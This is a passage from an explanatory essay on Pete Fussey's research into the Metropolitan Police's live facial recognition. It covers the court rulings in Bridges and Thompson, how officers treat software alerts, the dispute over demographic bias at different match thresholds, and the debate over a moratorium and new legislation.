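No statute explicitly allowed the police to use LFR. The Met's legal document listed several sources of law, but Fussey and Murray thought that only two could implicitly authorise it: the common law, which gives the police general powers to prevent crime, and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, under which the government issues a code of practice for surveillance cameras. The public could not learn from either when the police would use LFR or whom they would look for. The UK Supreme Court had also said in 2015, in a case about police records on a protester, that common law powers to collect information do not cover "intrusive methods". The Met's document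 was dated July 2018, after five deployments, and the researchers could not tell whether an earlier version existed.

On necessity, they criticised how the Met had weighed LFR's effects. The Met classed LFR as "non-intrusive" because it did not meet the definition of intrusive surveillance in a statute from 2000, and then seemed to treat it as harmless. It did not properly consider alternatives and largely ignored the effect on passers-by who were not on the watchlist. Greater Manchester Police, by contrast, stopped taking part in an LFR scheme at a shopping centre in 2018 because of the number of uninvolved people scanned.

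Fussey and Murray concluded it was "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. Good Morning America overstated this as "highly likely".

### What the courts have decided

When Fussey and Murray published their findings, Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was already suing South Wales Police over its use of LFR. He lost in the High Court but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. According to Big Brother Watch's summary of the ruling, the judges found too few limits on where the force could use LFR and whom it could put on a watchlist. They also found failings under data protection and equality law. Fussey contributed to a submission to the court by Tony Porter, then the Surveillance Camera Commissioner. It is hard to know how much difference this made, because Bridges's own lawyers also argued that the police had too much discretion.

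The ruling supports Fussey and Murray on legality, since they had found similar gaps in London, but it is less helpful to them on necessity. The Court of Appeal did not accept that the force's use of LFR had been disproportionate. It considered the effect on Bridges negligible, and held that a negligible effect does not carry more weight because many other people experience it too. This conflicts with Fussey and Murray's view that the police must give real weight to the effect on the whole crowd.

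In February 2024, the Met's live facial recognition (LFR) matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker walking near London Bridge, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the LFR policy that the Met adopted in September 2024. Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed their claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* on 21 April 2026.

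According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows live facial recognition in only three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations such as major events, and where intelligence suggests a particular person will be present. It limits who can go on a watchlist, and senior officers must authorise deployments and consider whether the cameras could have a chilling effect on protest. William Page, a legal academic writing for Inforrm, says the Met finds crime hotspots by dividing London into small hexagons and generally selecting those in the top quarter for crime in each police command area, though it also draws on "operational experience". The claimants said this phrase was too vague, but the judges took it to mean the force's collective knowledge rather than one officer's hunch.

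The decision undermines the suggestion that police need explicit legislation to use LFR lawfully, because the Met won without any. But Fussey and Murray had also written that published rules could help make police behaviour foreseeable, especially where no statute existed. The Met had almost no such rules during its trials but detailed ones by 2024, so its victory is compatible with much of their criticism.

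The claimants accepted that the police have the power to use LFR and did not object to its use at major events. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its statutory equality duty. Page points out that the court therefore never decided whether the Met's use of LFR is necessary. The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, which they regarded as speculative. Two months later, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that the Met planned to mount cameras on structures such as lampposts in the West End by the end of the year.

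Thompson says he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch has been raising money for it, but there is no public sign yet that he has permission. An appeal would concern the 2024 policy, and the courts did not rule on the Met's 2016 to 2019 trials in either his case or Bridges's. Those trials would probably have failed the standard in Bridges because they lacked clear rules about whom the police could look for and where. It is much less certain that they were also unnecessary.

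## What does he think AI does to policing, and what would he change?

Fussey's central claim is that live facial recognition (LFR) changes how the police come to suspect someone. Traditionally, an officer noticed something suspicious, then began to watch, and might later have to explain why. With LFR, the cameras watch everyone and the software picks out people for officers to suspect. This happens even when a match is correct, so more accurate software would not remove his objection.

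### Five changes to suspicion

In *Facial recognition* (2025), Fussey lists five ways the technology alters suspicion. Much of his evidence comes from his 2021 paper with Bethan Davies and Martin Innes, *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, which combined his observations of the Met's trials with theirs from South Wales.

LFR reverses the usual order of suspicion and surveillance. Police normally need a reason to suspect someone before intruding on their privacy, and they use that reason to show that the intrusion is necessary. LFR cameras scan everybody first, and the software and officers then rule out nearly everyone scanned. For the coronation of King Charles III in 2023, the Met used a watchlist of about 9,000 people and made one arrest.

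Suspicion also starts with software instead of human judgment. Unlike an officer explaining a hunch in court, the software cannot be questioned about how it arrived at a score. In Leicester Square in December 2018, a Met officer ran after someone only because the system had matched them to a watchlist photograph with a score of 0.57. The match was wrong, as the person in the photograph had moles that the passer-by did not have and eyes of a different colour.

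The watchlist shapes what officers expect. The sociologist David Matza used the term "bureaucratic suspicion" for the police habit of looking first at people already in their records, and Fussey thinks LFR strengthens it. South Wales Police colour-coded its watchlists, and operators became concerned when they could not find a person marked red, the colour for danger. One of its lists included people whom intelligence units suspected of picking pockets at concerts. Some officers considered a person's alleged offence when judging whether two faces matched, although the offence has no bearing on appearance.

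Fussey also argues that LFR blurs the line between open and covert surveillance. The law restricts covert surveillance more tightly. Police usually class LFR as open because people can see the cameras, but someone who reads a warning sign beside a police van can't find out whether they are on the watchlist. This is probably his weakest point, since police have always kept some lists of wanted people secret. But an officer carrying a list doesn't check it against every face in the street, as LFR does.

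Finally, the software can work differently for different groups, which may reinforce existing bias in policing while making it look objective. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police paused its use of LFR after academics found the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than others. Fussey calls unequal performance "a scientific fact" and cites a 2019 US government evaluation of 189 algorithms, which he says found it in all of them. The evaluators reported it in only a majority, so a force needs to test the system it uses.

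### How far officers trust the software

Davies and Innes's team spent 35 hours observing seven deployments in South Wales, and Fussey spent more than 50 hours at six in London. The two teams compared results only after collecting most of their data, so their agreement on several points is fairly good evidence for them.

In South Wales, trainers told operators to ignore the similarity score and look at the faces, but operators often read high scores aloud. On several occasions in London, a high score helped persuade officers to stop someone. Boredom may also have encouraged stops, since on some days officers had almost nothing to do for hours until an alert came.

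But officers did not always trust the system. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, it raised 2,632 alerts and operators considered only 78 (3%) credible. They accepted 80 of 268 (30%) at the other Welsh events, while officers in London acted on 26 of 42 (62%). Operators who see hundreds of poor matches probably become sceptical, whereas those who wait all day for one alert may be keener to act on it. The comparison is rough because South Wales Police began with many poor photographs and upgraded its software during the trial.

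Fussey and colleagues concluded that "assisted" facial recognition is a better name than "automated". The software determines whom officers consider, but officers choose the watchlist, the threshold, the camera angle and what to do about an alert. The Court of Appeal had objected to police discretion over watchlists and locations, but the researchers thought it had missed other uses of discretion, particularly in adjudicating alerts.

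Their account also shows that raising the threshold leaves the software to decide more cases without any officer seeing them. A force may therefore have to choose between fewer wrongful stops and more human judgment.

### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Fussey thinks having a person make the final decision, known as a "human in the loop", is important but easy to overrate. In his view, people rarely have the ability or motivation to examine a complex AI system objectively, and the software has already influenced the officer who is supposed to check it. Police often cite this human check in response to worries about automation. When they offer it as a substitute for accountability, he calls it "a Potemkin façade of regulation".

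The London trials support a moderate version of this argument, since the officers' checks probably spared some people a stop, but the officers still stopped the wrong person 14 times.

He is also unimpressed by AI ethics codes, because there are so many that a police force can choose the parts that suit it, and they often aren't legally binding. He prefers human rights law because it covers a wide range of harms and gives people a right to a remedy. Its three-part test also requires the police to justify an intrusion, rather than requiring the public to prove that it harmed them. Murray made a similar case in *Using Human Rights Law to Inform States’ Decisions to Deploy AI*, arguing that human rights law offers an agreed definition of harm, ways to hold governments to account and "red lines" that AI should not cross.

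Human rights law has weaknesses too. To decide whether a measure is necessary, a court usually weighs its usefulness against its harm, and Fussey admits that little is known about either when a technology is new. Judges may also consider the harm less serious than he does, as the Court of Appeal did when it called the effect on Ed Bridges negligible.

Fussey does not seem to have taken a public position on the risks of advanced AI in general.

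### What officers and the people they watch told him

Some of Fussey's own interviews raise a further problem for his preferred standard. Between January 2017 and March 2019, Fussey and Sandhu interviewed 57 people involved in digital surveillance in four large British police forces for *Surveillance arbitration in the era of digital policing* (2020). Much of the law these officers worked under was older than the tools they used, so they had to decide for themselves how it applied. Fussey and Sandhu call this "surveillance arbitration".

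Officers knew the rules for watching a suspect's house, but one described repeatedly checking a suspect's social media as "more of judgement call". Detectives often asked this officer's unit for everything about a suspect and the suspect's contacts. The officer would use a list of friends to confirm who the suspect was, but advised against passing on the full list. In undercover investigations of online child abuse, events moved so quickly that officers had to seek permission in advance for things they might never need to do.

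Some interviewees took unclear rules as permission. One said he would "happily gather whatever I bloody well can". The head of a gang unit used the term "ethical hackers" for colleagues who searched suspects' Facebook accounts on their own computers. Other officers were more careful, but mainly because they feared blame or had more data than they could analyse. Digital forensics officers said that search requests contained long justifications but were much vaguer about what the detective wanted to find.

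The rules that these officers complained about exist partly to protect human rights. If officers can turn them into paperwork for protecting themselves, they could do the same with a new human rights framework for LFR. Fussey's case for law over ethics codes therefore depends heavily on courts or inspectors who can check what police actually do.

Sandhu and Fussey's *The 'uberization of policing'?* (2021) used interviews to study software that predicts where crime will happen or who will be involved. Many officers were sceptical of the predictions, and a few were reluctant to use them. As with LFR, buying the software did not determine how much influence it would have.

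Interviews like these help explain how officers understand the rules and why they bend them, which official records seldom reveal. But they can't show how common a practice is. Fussey and Sandhu found many of their 57 participants through introductions from earlier ones, so the sample is not representative. An officer who boasts about ignoring privacy may also be exaggerating. Fussey's LFR research is stronger on this point, because he could compare what officers said with what they did.

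The research on chilling effects in Africa has similar limits. Stevens and colleagues (2023), including Fussey and Murray, interviewed people in Zimbabwe who had experienced state surveillance, both online and through older methods such as human informants. Participants described losing trust in others, and human rights defenders found it harder to organise. Fussey cites this study when he writes that facial recognition may have a chilling effect. The study is good evidence that surveillance can silence people, but it does not show that police facial recognition in London has the same effect, since Zimbabweans had much more reason to fear their government.

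### The dispute over bias

In August 2025, just before the Notting Hill Carnival, Fussey challenged the Met's claim that its LFR was in effect free of bias. The Guardian reported his objections and the force's reply in *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* (2025). The argument was about a test the Met had commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

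In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) described how 405 volunteers walked past live facial recognition cameras about 4,000 times during five police deployments in London and Cardiff. The surrounding crowds totalled about 132,000 people, but Mansfield disregarded matches involving them because he could not check who they were. He compared the recorded video with about 178,000 custody photographs, a list about 20 times longer than any the police had used, so that there would be enough errors to study.

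This table, compiled from his results, shows how many volunteers the system wrongly matched at each threshold and how often it recognised volunteers whose photographs were on the list. White volunteers made 45% of the passes, Black volunteers 29% and Asian volunteers 26%.

| Threshold | Wrongly matched | Asian | Black | White | Correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 33 | 8 | 22 | 3 | 94% |
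| 0.58 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 88% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 85% |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 89% |
| 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 82% |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79% |

Mansfield found a statistically significant bias against Black volunteers at 0.56 and 0.58, but not at 0.60 or above. He recommended that police use at least 0.60 where possible. By the time of the dispute, the Met was using 0.64.

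Fussey said that the Met was making sweeping claims on the basis of "just seven false matches". Seven people were wrongly matched, but they caused twelve false alerts between them. He also said that the laboratory had not assessed false matches at 0.64. Mansfield did test that setting, but the system made no errors, so he had none to compare between groups. Fussey was wrong about the procedure but right that the test could not show whether errors at 0.64 would affect all groups equally.

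Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of intelligence, replied that the force was relying on the findings of a world-renowned organisation. She said there was "no statistically significant bias" at 0.64. This is accurate, but weaker than saying there is no bias. Mansfield called a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. When a test yields very few errors, a real difference between groups can easily fail to meet this standard.

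At 0.64, for example, Black volunteers made roughly 1,160 passes without a false match. If the true error rate for them were one in 1,000, a test of this size would still have about a 31% chance of finding no errors.

The results at 0.60 are more worrying than Mansfield's finding of no significant difference suggests. If everyone had faced the same risk, the chance that none of the seven wrongly matched people would be white is about 1.5%. This rough calculation combines Asian and Black volunteers after the results were known, which makes a striking pattern easier to find. Still, the pattern looks like a smaller version of the clear bias at 0.56, so it would be unwise to assume it was luck.

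The Met argues more convincingly that a high threshold makes errors rare for everyone. It reported 26 false matches in 2024 and eight in 2025 up to August, or one for every 33,000 faces, which implies that it scanned about 1.1 million faces. At that rate, even a large disparity between groups would affect few people, and Mansfield counted a system as fair if differences between groups had virtually no practical effect. A high threshold also means that the Met misses more of the people it wants to find.

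A good result for one product is also weak evidence about another. Mansfield found that the Met's system for retrospective searches was correct every time, for every group. But the laboratory found bias when it tested the different software used with the Police National Database. The UK government said in its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* that it had asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

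### Does he want a moratorium?

In *Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025), Fussey and Murray propose a "due diligence framework" for police use of the technology, meant to prevent harm before a deployment instead of leaving courts to deal with it afterwards. The book covers how to identify the benefits of live facial recognition and how well the Met looked for possible harm to human rights. It also introduces the idea of "compound human rights harm", where one system can damage several rights in connected ways.

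In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026), Asress Gikay, a senior lecturer in law at Brunel University of London, described their position as a moratorium but gave no supporting quotation. The label fits their position in 2019 better, when Verdict reported that they had called on the Met to stop using facial recognition. A due diligence framework sets conditions for using a technology, although a force that could not meet them would presumably have to stop.

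Fussey's recent statements also suggest that he wants conditions on police use of technology. "Few would doubt the right of police to use technology", he told The Guardian, but he said they needed proper accountability and had to respect human rights. He advises police forces in the UK and abroad on using LFR, so he probably doesn't oppose it outright.

Gikay argues that a ban or moratorium would take away an effective tool, and points out that the Met used LFR to arrest more than 900 wanted people in a year. He also thinks either would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence lawmakers need to write good rules. He compares today's critics to the academics and campaigners who opposed CCTV, which he says people now widely consider indispensable for solving crimes.

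His point about evidence is partly right. Testing the software's accuracy does not require police to stop anyone, since Mansfield did it with volunteers and recorded video. But Fussey learned how officers respond to alerts by watching them make real stops, and a complete ban would have made that research impossible. A moratorium with an exception for independently supervised trials would mostly avoid this problem. Gikay's complaint about "academic theories untested in operational environments" does not apply to Fussey, who watched officers use LFR in live operations.

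The two men disagree less about regulation than Gikay's language suggests. Gikay wants an act of Parliament with more detailed rules beneath it, limits on which offences can justify LFR, and independent approval for some deployments. He also wants an independent body to enforce standards and a single place to complain. These measures would address much of what Fussey has criticised, though Gikay is more confident that the benefits justify still using LFR while the government writes the rules.

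### The spread of LFR and plans for a new law

The Home Office opened its consultation in December 2025. It asked whether a new law should cover all biometric technology used by law enforcement, including systems that try to infer people's emotions or actions. It also asked whether the law should be flexible enough to include future tools without Parliament considering each one. That flexibility would help the law keep up with technology, but could let ministers approve intrusive new tools with less scrutiny.

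Police have meanwhile continued to expand their use of LFR. Wilding and Booth counted at least 13 forces that had deployed it. The Met plans to install permanent cameras in the West End, and Croydon got them earlier, according to the London Assembly. Assembly member Zoë Garbett has called on the Met to stop using LFR immediately and wants a law restricting it to the most serious crimes.

The Met's results have improved greatly since Fussey watched its trials. The blogger morganhalewriter, in *The Watching Cut*, reports that the force deployed LFR 203 times between September 2024 and September 2025, with 2,077 alerts, 962 arrests and ten publicly confirmed false matches. If those ten are all the errors, about one alert in 200 was wrong, compared with at least a third in the trials. This greatly weakens the accuracy argument against LFR, but it doesn't address Fussey's objection to scanning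 everyone without prior suspicion, which applies to more people as the cameras spread.
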